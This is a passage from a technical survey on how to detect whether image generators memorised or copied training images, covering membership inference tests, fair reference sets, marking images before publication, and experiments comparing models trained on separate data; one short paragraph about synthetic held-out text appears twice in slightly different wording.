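They then measured the gap for published models. On CIFAR-10, it ranged from −0.35 for PFGM++, a relative of diffusion models, to +0.18 for an older GAN. Overfitting cannot produce a positive gap, so other factors evidently also move the gap away from zero, and a small negative gap is weak evidence of overfitting. A slightly negative gap can also be expected without overfitting because the third step fits the widths to the training images. Randomly relabelling the real images as training or held-out and repeating all four steps would show how large a gap to expect by chance.

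### Membership inference

Membership inference makes the same comparison for one image at a time. *DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026) treats it as a hypothesis test, where the null hypothesis is that the image was not in the training set. The auditor calculates a score for the image, such as its loss, and flags the image if the score is below a threshold. Held-out images serve as the reference set, and the share of them that the threshold flags is the false-positive rate. The true-positive rate is the share of training images that it flags.

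An average measure such as the AUC can make these tests look better than they are. Joseph and Hoshen (2026), in *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models*, found that the plain loss had an AUC of 0.85 for a CIFAR-10 model but detected only 7% of the training images at a false-positive rate of 1%.

The plain loss is a poor way to identify training images because some images are easier to denoise than others. A held-out image of a blue sky can have a lower loss than a training image of a crowded street. *Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models via Quantile Regression* (2023) addresses this by training a small model on the losses of held-out images to predict a threshold for each new image.

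Joseph and Hoshen instead compare each image with itself at different noise levels. They assume that a difficult image has a high loss at every level, while memorisation lowers the loss mainly at some of them. If ℓ is the logarithm of the loss, their score is

r = ℓ(middle level) − ½ · [ℓ(lower level) + ℓ(higher level)]

Suppose the unseen sky has losses of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01 at the three levels, and the training street has 0.16, 0.06 and 0.04. The street has the higher loss at every level, but the sky's score is 0 and the street's is ln(0.06/0.08), or −0.29, because the street's middle loss is 25% below the geometric mean of its other two.

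Do and Alabi begin with the exact denoiser, which predicts a weighted average of the training images. With a training set of −1 and +1, its prediction for an input of 0 is 0, so 0 looks perfectly reconstructed although it was not in the training set. They therefore also measure how widely the training images in the average are spread. This spread is 1 for the input 0, but close to 0 for a training image at low noise. On CIFAR-10, their method detected 50.8% of training images at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 16.1% for the best earlier method with the same number of queries. On ImageNet, it detected 14.3%.

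Most of these experiments use small models that have seen each image many times. Joseph and Hoshen trained their CIFAR-10 model on 25,000 images, passing through the set about 4,000 times. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested more realistic conditions in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, using images from Stable Diffusion's original training data. They point out that many earlier studies overstated their success, either by training a finished model further on a small collection or by taking the unseen images from a different source.

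The table shows the share of training images that each test detected. Joseph and Hoshen shrank the photographs in Tiny ImageNet and STL-10 to the size of CIFAR-10 images.

| Model | Study | False-positive rate | Plain loss | Study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, CIFAR-10 | Joseph and Hoshen | 1% | 7% | 62% |
| Diffusion, Tiny ImageNet | Joseph and Hoshen | 1% | 3% | 12% |
| Diffusion, STL-10 | Joseph and Hoshen | 1% | 3% | 10% |
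| Flow matching, CIFAR-100 | Joseph and Hoshen | 1% | 6–35% | 29–93% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5 | Qi and colleagues | 5% | 5–7% | 14–17% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Qi and colleagues | 5% | 1% | 18% |

The wide range for flow matching comes from nine models that differ in what the network predicts and in how the training loss measures its error. Most of the variation came from the choice of loss. Detection was lowest when the loss measured error in the clean image and highest when it measured error in the noise.

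For Stable Diffusion 1, the plain loss flags 5% of the training images, which is no better than guessing. Qi and colleagues use a method that needs only finished pictures, not the network's predictions. They reword an image's caption in several ways, generate pictures from the new captions, and measure how similar these are to the original image. If the model was trained on that image and caption, they expect the pictures to stay similar to the original despite small changes in wording.

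The evidence from any one image is weak, but combining many images strengthens it. The AUC was about 0.66 for single images and rose above 0.95 for sets of 30 that were either all in the training data or all outside it. That rise is plausible, since averaging 30 independent scores with bell-shaped distributions would raise an AUC of 0.66 to about 0.99. A photographer with a large portfolio could therefore get a much clearer answer than someone with a single picture.

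Detecting training images is far easier for fine-tuned models, which developers make by training an existing model further on a smaller collection. Joseph and Hoshen subtract the log loss of the original model from that of the fine-tuned one, which removes nearly all the differences in difficulty between images. On three fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion, this method detected between 97% and 99.8% of the added images at a false-positive rate of 1%. The method requires access to the original model and cannot identify the images used to train that model.

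Even a false-positive rate of 1% can be too high. If 100 of 10,000 suspected images were in the training set, the CIFAR-10 test in the table would correctly flag 62 of them and wrongly flag 99 others. Joseph and Hoshen, like Do and Alabi, also choose their settings using images whose membership they already know, and an outside auditor may not have such images.

### Overfitting without copies, and copies without a gap

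A model can overfit without copying its training data. For example, suppose a model learns only the average of ten training numbers, drawn from a population with a variance of 1, and generates numbers from a bell curve around that average. The expected squared distance from the average is 0.9 for the training numbers and 1.1 for held-out numbers from the same population, because each training number pulled the average towards itself. The model has overfitted, but it has stored only the average, which is not enough to recover the ten training numbers.

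Image models can behave similarly. Removing a little noise from a photograph is much easier than producing the photograph from pure noise, and a model may denoise its training images slightly better than held-out ones without ever reproducing them. This would explain why Carlini and colleagues could identify far more CIFAR-10 training images by their loss than they could extract. Results for published ImageNet models are consistent with this. Their FLD gaps, from −0.40 to −0.99, are larger than any that Jiralerspong and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, yet Stein and colleagues, who supplied the generated images, found no conclusive evidence of pixel-level copying in those images.

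A model can also copy a training image without a detectable gap between its average losses on training and held-out images. Suppose one picture occurs 100 times among 50,000 training images, and the model has memorised it so well that its loss is 0. The other training images and 10,000 held-out images both have an average loss of 0.1000. The overall training average is then 0.0998, a gap of 0.0002. If losses typically vary by 0.05 from image to image, chance alone would produce differences of about 0.0005, so the gap is undetectable. The model could still produce this picture in one of every 500 outputs, its share of the training set.

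If the developers had chosen the held-out set at random without removing duplicates, the picture would make up about the same share of both sets, and the expected gap would fall to zero. A model can also copy without overfitting. If a logo makes up 1% of the pictures in a population, a model that matches the population perfectly will produce the logo in 1% of its outputs, and each of those outputs will match a training image.

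Stable Diffusion 1.4's plain loss barely distinguishes training images from unseen ones, with an AUC of 0.53 in tests by Qi and colleagues, but the model reproduces some heavily duplicated images almost exactly. On CIFAR-10, the GAN MHGAN had an FLD gap of only −0.01. Jiralerspong and colleagues still found near-copies among the outputs of every CIFAR-10 model whose images they ranked, especially of one car that appears several times in the training set.

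Checking each image's loss can reveal memorisation that the average loss hides. In the example with 50,000 images, the repeated picture has a loss of 0, while most others are near 0.1. But a picture of a plain blue sky might also have a loss close to 0, so an auditor looking for unusually low losses must first correct for how easy each image is.

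## Where a fair reference set can come from

Most of the tests so far compare training images with images the model never saw. If the two groups also differ in some other way, a test may detect that difference instead of memorisation.

The reference images should come from the same source as the training images. Suppose a portrait generator learned from studio photographs, and the reference set consists of party snapshots. The outputs will be closer to the studio photographs even if the model has memorised none of them, so the test gives a false alarm. The test can also miss real overfitting if the reference images are plainer than the training images, because the model may denoise the plainer images just as well without having seen them.

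The reference images also need the same processing as the training images. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) gives an example from text. Project Gutenberg, a library of free electronic books, adds a preface to each book, and at some point a web link in it changed from ".htm" to ".html". Earlier researchers had compared books in a language model's training set with books that the library added later. Using small differences like this one, a simple program recognised 55.1% of the training books at a false-positive rate of 1%, without querying the language model. Resizing and compression can cause the same problem with images. Shrinking and re-enlarging only the reference images makes them blurrier and easier to denoise, which hides overfitting.

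Training images in the reference set also hide copying, because the model responds to them as it does to other training images. Near-duplicates, which are common on the web, have the same effect. Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models*, looked for images that Stable Diffusion's developers had not used. They started with 160,000 candidates and rejected about 75% because their CLIP embeddings were too close to that of a training image. The limit was strict, since only about 8% of the candidates it narrowly excluded were real duplicates. They found no duplicates in a random sample of 300 of the remaining images.

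Removing near-duplicates of training images from the reference set alone creates a new difference between the two sets, because the training set keeps its common and repeated pictures. Outputs will then tend to be closer to the training set even if the model copies nothing. It is better to group near-duplicates before dividing the collection into training and reference sets, and to keep each group within one set.

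How closely the reference images should resemble the suspected training images depends on the question. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that membership tests often flag unseen items that resemble a training item. If a photographer claims that a company trained on one particular frame from a series, the unpublished frames are therefore a better comparison than unrelated pictures. Unrelated pictures would make false alarms seem rarer than they are.

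A reference set that is too small makes the result erratic, with errors in either direction. With 500 reference images, a false-positive rate of 1% depends on the five that look most like training images. Dubiński and colleagues found that some selections of test images gave results almost ten times better than others, so they averaged their results over 100 random selections.

### A random split before training

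The best reference set is a random part of the collection that the developers set aside before training. It has the same source and processing as the training set, and it makes the relabelling test exact. Nobody has to judge which images are comparable, although someone still has to deal with the duplicates. Stable Diffusion has no such set, though setting aside 100,000 of its two billion images would have removed only 0.005% of the training data.

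DataComp, a public benchmark for building image collections, provides random splits. Its organisers gathered 12.8 billion captioned pictures and drew smaller pools from them at random, the largest with 1.28 billion. Anyone who trains a generator on one of these pools can draw held-out images from the rest of the collection. Das and colleagues recommend such collections for testing membership methods, but the models they list so far for the image pools are image-recognition networks, not generators.

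Most of these models were trained only on images that passed a quality filter, so the held-out images must pass the same filter. This works if the filter's result for each image depends only on that image. A filter that keeps one copy of each repeated image is harder to apply fairly, because its result also depends on the other images in the pool.

### The official test split

Many research collections come with an official test set, which is as good as a random split if its makers chose it at random and removed near-duplicates. To check how much the choice matters, Majhi and Bagchi tested their small CIFAR-10 generators once against the official test images and once against training images that each model had not used. The table shows how many of the 24 models that copied almost nothing were flagged by each score.

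| Score | Source of the p-value | Official test images | Unused training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z_U | Bell curve | 12 | 10 |
| Nearest-neighbour fraction | Relabelling | 7 | 7 |
| Z_U | Relabelling | 5 | 5 |
| C_T | Relabelling | 6 | 4 |
| Overlap at all distances | Relabelling | 4 | 2 |
| Small-scale overlap | Relabelling | 0 | 1 |
| Count of near-duplicates | Relabelling | 0 | 0 |

Three of the 24 models used the whole training set, which left no unused images, so both columns use the test images for those three. Every score detected all four copying models with either reference set.

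The nearest-neighbour fraction flagged seven models both times, but not the same seven. The p-value rose from 0.016 to 0.77 for a model trained on 5,000 images and fell from 0.08 to 0.02 for one trained on 1,000 images.

This shows that a p-value near 0.05 is weak evidence when it comes from a single reference set. It does not show that the official test images are a poor match, because two random draws of held-out images would also give different p-values. Only repeated draws could show how much of the change is due to chance.

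### Images matched afterwards

Without a split, an auditor can look for images that resemble the training images. In *GenAI Confessions*, Bohacek and Farid (2025) built a collection called STROLL to test this approach. It contains 100 pairs of similar outdoor scenes and objects, which they photographed around San Francisco with a smartphone over two days. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on one photograph from each pair and kept the other as a reference.

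They then gave the model each photograph with a caption and used it to generate variations. A strength setting controls how far a variation may depart from the photograph, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (the model ignores the photograph). At each of six strengths, they made ten variations and recorded the distance between the photograph and the closest one. At a strength of 0.02, the two groups did not differ detectably. At 0.8, variations on the training photographs were closer to the originals by 2.1 standard deviations. New captions for the training photographs reduced this difference to 1.6.

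A classifier using the six distances detected 74% of the training photographs at a false-positive rate of 1%. But each test used only about 40 reference images, which is too few to establish such a low rate, because 1% of 40 is less than one image.

The photographs in each pair are alike in camera, place and time. If a coin toss decides which one goes into training, the pairs form a particularly sensitive random split. But once a model has been trained, it is too late to take such photographs. Bohacek and Farid tested 74 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had memorised, and used the image generator DALL-E 2 to make a partner for each from its caption. This compares real images with generated ones, which may differ for reasons unrelated to training. They have some evidence that the difference is small, because DALL-E versions of the STROLL reference photographs gave much the same distances as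 the photographs themselves.

*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) likewise generates its held-out examples, using a language model. It tested this method on 1,400 blog posts by one author and on a large public collection of texts. The generated examples have to match the real writing closely, or the test will detect differences between real and generated text instead of whether the model was trained on the real text.

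It tested them on 1,400 blog posts by one author and on a large public collection of texts. The imitations have to match the real writing closely, or the test will pick up differences between the two instead of signs that the model was trained on the real writing.

Dubiński and colleagues matched real images instead. After removing duplicates, they took their candidates from a part of LAION whose captions had been machine-translated into English. A simple classifier could tell these captions from those of the training images with 90% accuracy, so they trained three classifiers in turn and kept only the training images whose captions all three misclassified as translations. The resulting dataset, LAION-mi, has about 40,000 training images and about 40,000 reference images, and a new classifier could tell the two groups apart little better than chance.

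On LAION-mi, their best membership test detected 2.5% of the training images at a false-positive rate of 1%. The same test detected 97.3% after they trained Stable Diffusion further on 633 Pokémon pictures. Another test, which compares each image with a picture generated from its caption, detected 0.35% on LAION-mi, which is worse than guessing. That result suggests that the training and reference images in LAION-mi still differ in some way that makes this test more likely to flag the reference images.

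### Later images and blind classifiers

Later or unrelated images are the easiest reference images to find and the least reliable. Images published after a model's release cannot be in its training set, but they also show newer phones, clothes and cars. The model may perform better on older images only because it was trained on other pictures from the same period, so a test could wrongly flag those older images as training images.

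Das and colleagues measured such differences with blind classifiers, which are designed to separate training data from reference data without using the model. These classifiers beat the best published membership tests on all eight collections studied. The table shows four of the collections, with the share of training items each method detected.

| Collection | How the reference data differ | False-positive rate | Best membership test | Blind classifier |
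|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | At least six years later | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Added to the library later | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-mi captions | Translated, then matched | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Research preprints | One month later | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

In LAION-mi, the classifier used short strings of characters. Some original captions contained stray Russian letters or a special kind of space, which the translation program rarely or never produced. Each of these characters appears in well under 1% of captions, so the two sets of captions can look alike on average even when unusual captions are easy to tell apart.

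If a blind classifier succeeds, a membership test might be relying on the same clues. The sets could still differ even if the classifier fails, since a better one might succeed.

One can also try to subtract the effect of a mismatch between the reference set and the suspected training data. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) runs the same test on a second model that was not trained on the data, and counts only the accuracy above that baseline. If the test is 70% accurate on the second model and 75% accurate on the suspected one, only the extra five points can be evidence of training, and even those are uncertain if the two models respond differently to the mismatch.

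### The argument that membership cannot be proved

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that better matching cannot solve the problem. Their argument has three premises:

1. A proof needs a known false-alarm rate, which outsiders cannot measure directly because they cannot retrain the model without the image.
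2. Other images can replace retraining only if the owner chose the suspected image at random from among them, and the choice affected the model in no other way.
3. Ordinary images do not meet this condition.

It follows that a membership test cannot prove that a model learned from an ordinary image.

To see why the second premise matters, suppose that models trained without a certain photograph have a low loss on it half the time, depending on chance events in training, but always have a high loss on other unseen pictures. Flagging the photograph whenever its loss is low would then give a false alarm for half of these models, but the false-alarm rate estimated from the other pictures would be zero.

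Publication can also affect the model indirectly. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random and might equally have picked Leo Osborne. A model trained without the novels would still assign the published name a higher probability, because its training data would include reviews and encyclopaedia articles about them. The same problem arises with a famous photograph if the training set contains posters and parodies of it.

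One reply is to compare images from just before and just after the developers stopped collecting data. Zhang and colleagues object that this comparison covers only a narrow period, that the stated cutoff date may be wrong, and that the developers may have visited a website much earlier. In that last case, none of the suspected images would be in the training set, even if older ones from the same site were.

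Another reply is that tests are improving, but this does not answer the argument, because a more accurate test still needs a known false-positive rate. In *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*, Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026) measure whether the loss falls when they move the model's noise prediction towards its prediction for a different caption. The loss has less room to fall for training images. Their method outperformed earlier ones on models with and without fine-tuning.

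Combining many images does not solve this problem either, because averaging reduces random errors but not a constant difference between the two sets. With more images, that difference looks more and more significant.

The most persuasive reply is that a court may not need this standard of proof. Closely matched images can support other evidence, particularly if blind classifiers fail to separate them. But the size of the remaining mismatch is unknown, so nobody can say how much weight the result deserves.

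Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the argument does not apply to researchers who train the model themselves and can repeat the training. They also exclude extraction, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce a detailed photograph by coincidence. However, extraction does not show which website the developers took the photograph from.

### Marking images before publication

Owners can create a fair reference set by making N versions of an image, publishing one at random and keeping the rest for comparison. If the model had no contact with the published version, the chance that it ranks among the k versions most familiar to the model is at most k/N. With 100 versions, flagging the published one only if it ranks first gives a false-positive rate of at most 1%.

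Two versions of each image are enough if the owner has many images. *RepoMark* (2025) describes a scheme in which the owner makes two slightly different versions of each file, publishes one at random and keeps the other private. The private version is then a nearly perfect reference for the published one. Suppose a photographer does this with 20 pictures, and the published version later scores as more familiar to the model for 15 of them. A score of 15 or more would occur by chance only 2.1% of the time.

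Another method is to insert canaries, which are meaningless test items that nobody has a reason to repost or imitate. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding a random string in the code of a web page. A photographer could similarly include a random pattern among their pictures, but a developer's filters might remove it. The final rounds of training for Stable Diffusion 1.4, for example, used only pictures that a program had rated as attractive. Developers who want to audit their own model can avoid this problem by tossing a coin to decide whether to add each of many test images to the training set.

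The grey borders that Kriplani and colleagues add to training images work on the same principle. The other brightness values a border could have had serve as the reference set, so the method needs no matching image. It gives a score for each image, but Kriplani and colleagues list heavy duplication as a weakness. A likely reason is that copies of the same picture receive different borders, so the model has no single brightness to memorise.

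All these methods require someone to act before training, so they cannot help with pictures that are already in a finished model.

### When the training data are secret

Developers of many commercial models do not disclose their training data. An auditor of such a model has no confirmed training images and cannot be sure that the reference images were left out of training.

For Midjourney, Bohacek and Farid used ten images that the model could reproduce almost exactly, and treated this as evidence that they were in its training set. This approach is reasonable, but it selects the images that are easiest to detect. Success with them is little evidence of how well detection works on training images that the model did not memorise.

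Even a public list can be inaccurate. LAION contains web addresses rather than images, and Dubiński and colleagues found that about 10% of the links no longer worked. Others may lead to a different picture from the one the developers downloaded. Counting images the model never trained on as training images makes memorisation seem weaker than it is.

### Generated images in the reference set

People post generated pictures on the web, where auditors may collect them by mistake. If a search set contains a model's earlier outputs, a new output may match one of them and look like a copy of a training image. In a reference set, such pictures cause the opposite error and hide real memorisation, because a model's own outputs score at least as high on measures of familiarity as its training images.

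Zhao, Meintz and colleagues (2026), in *MGI*, measured this effect. The table shows the share of training images detected at a false-positive rate of 1%. The existing test, ICAS, compares how probable an image is with and without its caption or class label. The two Stable Diffusion models had been trained further on 2,500 photographs, which served as the training images.

| Model | ICAS, against held-out photographs | ICAS, against the model's own outputs | Zhao and colleagues' method, against the model's own outputs |
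|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | 98.7% | 61.9% | 99.3% |
| RAR | 72.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| LlamaGen | 17.2% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 35.7% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 31.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

A few of the model's own outputs in the reference set can spoil a test. If these outputs make up 2% of the reference images and all score higher than any training image, a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate will detect no training images.

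The method of Zhao and colleagues first removes the generated pictures, using the model's autoencoder. Let A(x) be the image x after one pass through the encoder and decoder. They calculate

ρ = ‖x − A(x)‖² / ‖A(x) − A(A(x))‖²

A photograph usually loses more detail in the first pass than in the second, so ρ is high. A generated picture has already come out of the decoder, so the first pass changes it less and ρ is lower. For models that use tokens, the method also measures how closely the image's code fits the fixed list of visual patterns. It then applies an ordinary membership test to the remaining images.

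The filter works even on near-identical pairs. Zhao and colleagues tested 169 pairs, each made up of a training image that RAR had memorised and RAR's reproduction of it. At a false-positive rate of 5%, their method identified 93.5% of the originals, while none of the three earlier methods identified more than 3%.

If the training set contains pictures generated by an older model, a fair reference set should contain the same proportion of them, so removing every generated picture would be wrong. A random split made before training gives both sets about the same proportion, and the reference set cannot contain outputs from the model being tested because that model does not exist yet.

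## How to show that a model makes images it was not trained on

Suppose a generator produces a picture of a lighthouse, and a web search finds a closely matching real photograph that is not on the list of training images. Such a match can come about in several ways, so it does not by itself prove that the model can make realistic pictures it was not trained on.

An output may match a photograph that seems to be absent from the training set because the model has learned a common type of picture. If thousands of people have photographed a lighthouse from the same car park, a good model will produce a similar view that resembles many of their photographs. The match may also be a coincidence, which is more likely when the search set is larger. Or the training set may contain a cropped version of the photograph under another web address, in which case the output is an ordinary copy.

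| Explanation | Other real photographs that match as closely | Best match for a new photograph of the same kind | Accidental details in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common type of picture | Many | Usually as close | Few |
| Luck in a large search set | Few | Occasionally as close | Few |
| Duplicate in the training set | Only versions of the same photograph | Rarely as close | Many |

Accidental details are the most useful clue to whether a model copied a particular photograph. A model could learn where a lighthouse stands from other people's photographs, but not where a passing gull was when that photograph was taken. Developers can also delete the suspected duplicate from the training set and train the model again. If the new model still produces the match, the duplicate cannot be the cause.

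Some resemblance to unseen images is normal. Using their overlap score, Majhi and Bagchi found that the outputs of a model trained on 200 images had 132 regions of overlap with training images and 7 with held-out ones. For a model trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the counts were 13 and 14. The second model's outputs resembled unseen photographs about as often as training photographs, as we would expect if it had learned common types of picture.

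### Two models with no training images in common

One matching photograph tells us about one output. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, tested whether a diffusion model's outputs in general depend on its particular training images:

1. Remove near-duplicates from a collection, then draw two sets of N images with none in common.
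2. Train the same kind of network on each set.
3. Start both models from the same random noise and let each generate an image.
4. Compare the two outputs with each other, and compare each output with the nearest image in its own training set.

One experiment trained pairs of models, each with 7.6 million weights, on different sets of celebrity portraits from CelebA at 80 by 80 pixels. With up to 100 portraits per model, each model reproduced its own training images, so the same noise led to two different faces. With 1,000, the outputs still resembled training portraits but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two models produced nearly identical faces from the same noise, and these faces did not resemble the images in either training set.

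Bedroom photographs gave a similar result. With 100 training images, the two models combined pieces of training photographs, and with 100,000 they produced nearly the same new bedrooms. The number of images needed depends on the picture size and the network. With a different network and bedroom images of 32 by 32 pixels, 20,000 images per model were enough.

The two models must draw the same face because of something they share besides the noise: the population that both training sets came from, the design of the network, or the way it was trained. The first model's training images cannot be the reason, because the second model was not trained on them. The shared noise is not enough on its own, since the same noise led to different faces when the training sets were small.

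Duplicates could undermine this argument, because if both sets contained the same photograph, both models might copy it and so agree. Kadkhodaie and colleagues therefore removed images with a cosine similarity above 0.95. But their filter compared pixels, so it would not remove two different photographs of the same actor. Both models could learn that actor's face, and identity leakage could then be missed because the models agree. Ruling this out would require keeping each person's photographs within one set.

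Rare copying could also go unnoticed, because two models might agree for 999 starting noises out of 1,000 and copy a training image for the last one. It makes sense to check the pairs that disagree first, although disagreement alone does not prove copying. Kadkhodaie and colleagues show one case in which two models, each trained on 100,000 portraits, started from the same noise, diverged about halfway through sampling, and produced different new faces.

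The test does not work in this form for GANs and VAEs, as Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) explain in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*. Two equally good GANs can turn the same random numbers into different pictures, because rotating the space of random numbers changes which input gives which picture but not how often each picture appears. In a diffusion model, the training images determine the best denoiser at every noise level, so the inputs cannot be reassigned in this way.

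Training a second model also takes a lot of computation. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, tried a check that needs only one model. They added a little noise to a face, had the model remove it, and then did the same to the result. A model trained on 10 faces turned unseen faces into very different images, apparently training images, and the second round produced almost the same images again. With a model trained on 100,000 faces, the results did not settle on fixed images in this way.

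### What agreement leaves open

Two models can agree and both be wrong. Let f_S be the denoiser that results from training set S, f̄ the average of such denoisers over many possible training sets, and f* the best denoiser for the whole population. For a noisy image y,

average of ‖f_S(y) − f*(y)‖² = ‖f̄(y) − f*(y)‖² + average of ‖f_S(y) − f̄(y)‖²

The first term on the right is the squared bias, an error that every training set produces. The second is the variance, which measures how much the result depends on the choice of training set. Comparing two models trained on separate sets measures only the variance, because the comparison does not involve f*.

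The straight-line denoiser from the first section, which turned a starting value of 0.50 into 0.30, is an extreme case. If the population contains only −1 and +1, any two training sets with equal numbers of each lead to the same line. The two models therefore produce exactly the same output, 0.30, which is not in the population.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues found a shared bias in real networks by training them on artificial pictures of a disk. The pictures varied in only five ways: the disk's horizontal position, vertical position, size and brightness, and the brightness of the background. At low noise, the best denoiser would keep only these five kinds of variation. The networks also kept wave-like patterns along the disk's edge and across the background, even after training on 100,000 pictures. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also rearranged the pixels of every face in a set of photographs in the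 same way. This makes the task no harder in principle, because the rearrangement can be undone, but the networks denoised the rearranged faces much worse, evidently because their bias suits ordinary photographs.

Much of the agreement between models may come from fairly simple properties of the images. Wang and colleagues compared trained networks with a linear denoiser, which uses only the training set's mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, a record of how pixel values vary together:

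D(y) = μ + Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹(y − μ)

Here y is an image with added noise of variance σ², and I is the identity matrix. The formula keeps patterns that vary much more than the noise and shrinks the rest towards the mean. Two separate sets of 30,000 portraits have almost the same mean and covariance, so the formula gives almost the same output for both. The trained networks' outputs looked similar to these linear predictions. When Wang and colleagues divided the images so that the two sets had different means or covariances, the networks' outputs were much less similar to each other.

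Agreement between models is therefore stronger evidence of a shared general layout than of realistic detail. Pavlova and Wei reached a similar conclusion after repeating the experiment with two other training methods. They found the same agreement when sampling began from pure noise. But when they added only a tiny amount of noise to a face (a standard deviation of 0.001, with pixel values between 0 and 1), two models, each trained on 100,000 faces, corrected it in noticeably different directions, and the cosine similarity of the corrections was only 0.55.

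A model can avoid copying its training images and still generate inaccurate ones. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on 1,000 or fewer images largely reproduced them. With 3,000 or more, outputs were no closer to the training images than to a control set. Yet the faces from models trained on 3,000 portraits were too smooth and too close to the average face. This bias faded as the training set grew and had disappeared at about 30,000 portraits. Detecting such a bias requires comparing the outputs with held-out photographs rather than with a second model's outputs, which would have the same bias.

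### From new images to copies during training

Whether a model copies also depends on when its developers stop training. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale portraits from CelebA. They generated 10,000 images at each of many points during training and used the one-third rule to count copies.

Image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. The number of steps before copying began was proportional to the number of training images, n. For a network with 4 million weights, it was roughly 300n. With 1,000 images, the model therefore produces good images without copying between about 100,000 and 300,000 steps. With 10,000 images, it does so until about 3 million steps. With fewer than about 330 images, copying would begin before the images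 became good.

The figure of 300 steps per training image does not hold for other set-ups. It would put the start of copying at 150,000 steps for 500 images, but a fifth of the outputs from Majhi and Bagchi's 500-image model were already copies after 100,000 steps. Bonnaire and colleagues also found that doubling the network's width roughly halved both the time it took to produce good images and the time it took to start copying.

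Larger training sets delay copying even when models get equal practice on each image. Bonnaire and colleagues used every training image at every step, so that all models had seen each of their images equally often, and the delay still grew in proportion to the size of the set. They attribute this to networks learning smooth functions before jagged ones. At low noise, the exact denoiser jumps from one training image to the next, like the nearly vertical step in the example with −1 and +1. A smooth curve fitted to many images is close to the best denoiser for the population, and the network needs much longer to learn the jumps.

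Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same proportional delay in much larger networks, with about 500 million weights. They trained these on between 2,048 and 16,384 images from CIFAR-10. By the end of training, the share of copies ranged from 1% for the largest training set to 100% for smaller ones. When they stopped the model trained on 16,384 images at the point where training and held-out losses separated, none of the 32,768 images they generated was a copy by their criterion. By the rule given earlier, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.01% of that model's outputs were copies.

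FID was also best at that point and got worse as copying increased, although in other tests a model that has stored its training set can get a good FID. FID got worse here because Favero and colleagues compared the outputs with all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, most of which the model had never seen. When the model repeated its own 16,384 training images, its outputs were less varied than the comparison set.

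They then combined the measurement over time with the test on separate training sets. They trained two models on 2,048 CelebA portraits each, with none in common, and generated images from the same noise at many points during training. At first, the two models produced nearly identical faces. Once memorisation began, their outputs became less alike, and each model's faces increasingly resembled its own training images.

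The training images, network and starting noise stayed the same in this experiment, so only the additional training can have turned new faces into copies. A model trained on about 2,000 portraits can make either new faces or copies depending on when training stops, so the training-set sizes in Kadkhodaie and colleagues' experiment are not fixed limits.

However, a model can become dependent on its training set before it starts copying images. Bonnaire and colleagues found that the loss on held-out images began to rise some time before copies appeared. They measured the loss at one low noise level, where the signal share s was about 0.98. Sesmat and colleagues, as described above, found the largest gap at intermediate noise levels, so measuring only at low noise may miss the first signs of overfitting.

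Models memorise some training images earlier than others. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that models trained on CelebA reproduced portraits with common features earlier than portraits with rare ones. This makes it harder to tell whether a close match is a copy, because typical portraits are the ones a model is most likely to match without copying and also the first ones it copies.

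### Mosaics of training images

A network can fail to match the exact denoiser in many ways, most of which would give poor images. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains why some convolutional networks produce plausible new images instead. These networks apply the same small filters at every position in an image, which limits them in two ways. The prediction for a pixel depends only on the patch of the image around it (locality), and the network treats a patch the same way wherever it lies (equivariance).

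Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best denoiser that obeys both limits. Let yⱼ be the noisy patch around pixel j, and let p stand for any patch of the same size from any training image. The prediction for pixel j is

Σₚ wₚ · (centre pixel of p), where wₚ is proportional to exp( −‖yⱼ − √s · p‖² / 2(1 − s) )

and the weights add up to 1. The weights have the same form as those of the exact denoiser in the first section, but they compare patches instead of whole images. As the noise decreases, each pixel settles on a single training patch. Distant pixels can settle on patches from different photographs, so the finished image is a mosaic.

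Their simplest example has two training images, one entirely black and one entirely white, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. The exact denoiser can produce only those two images. With the patch denoiser, every pixel ends up black or white and must match most of the pixels in the patch around it. A single white pixel on a black background breaks this rule, because the other eight pixels in its patch are black. Vertical stripes two pixels wide satisfy it. A picture 32 pixels wide has 16 pairs of columns, and each pair can be black or white, so the rule allows at least 2¹⁶, or 65,536, different pictures.

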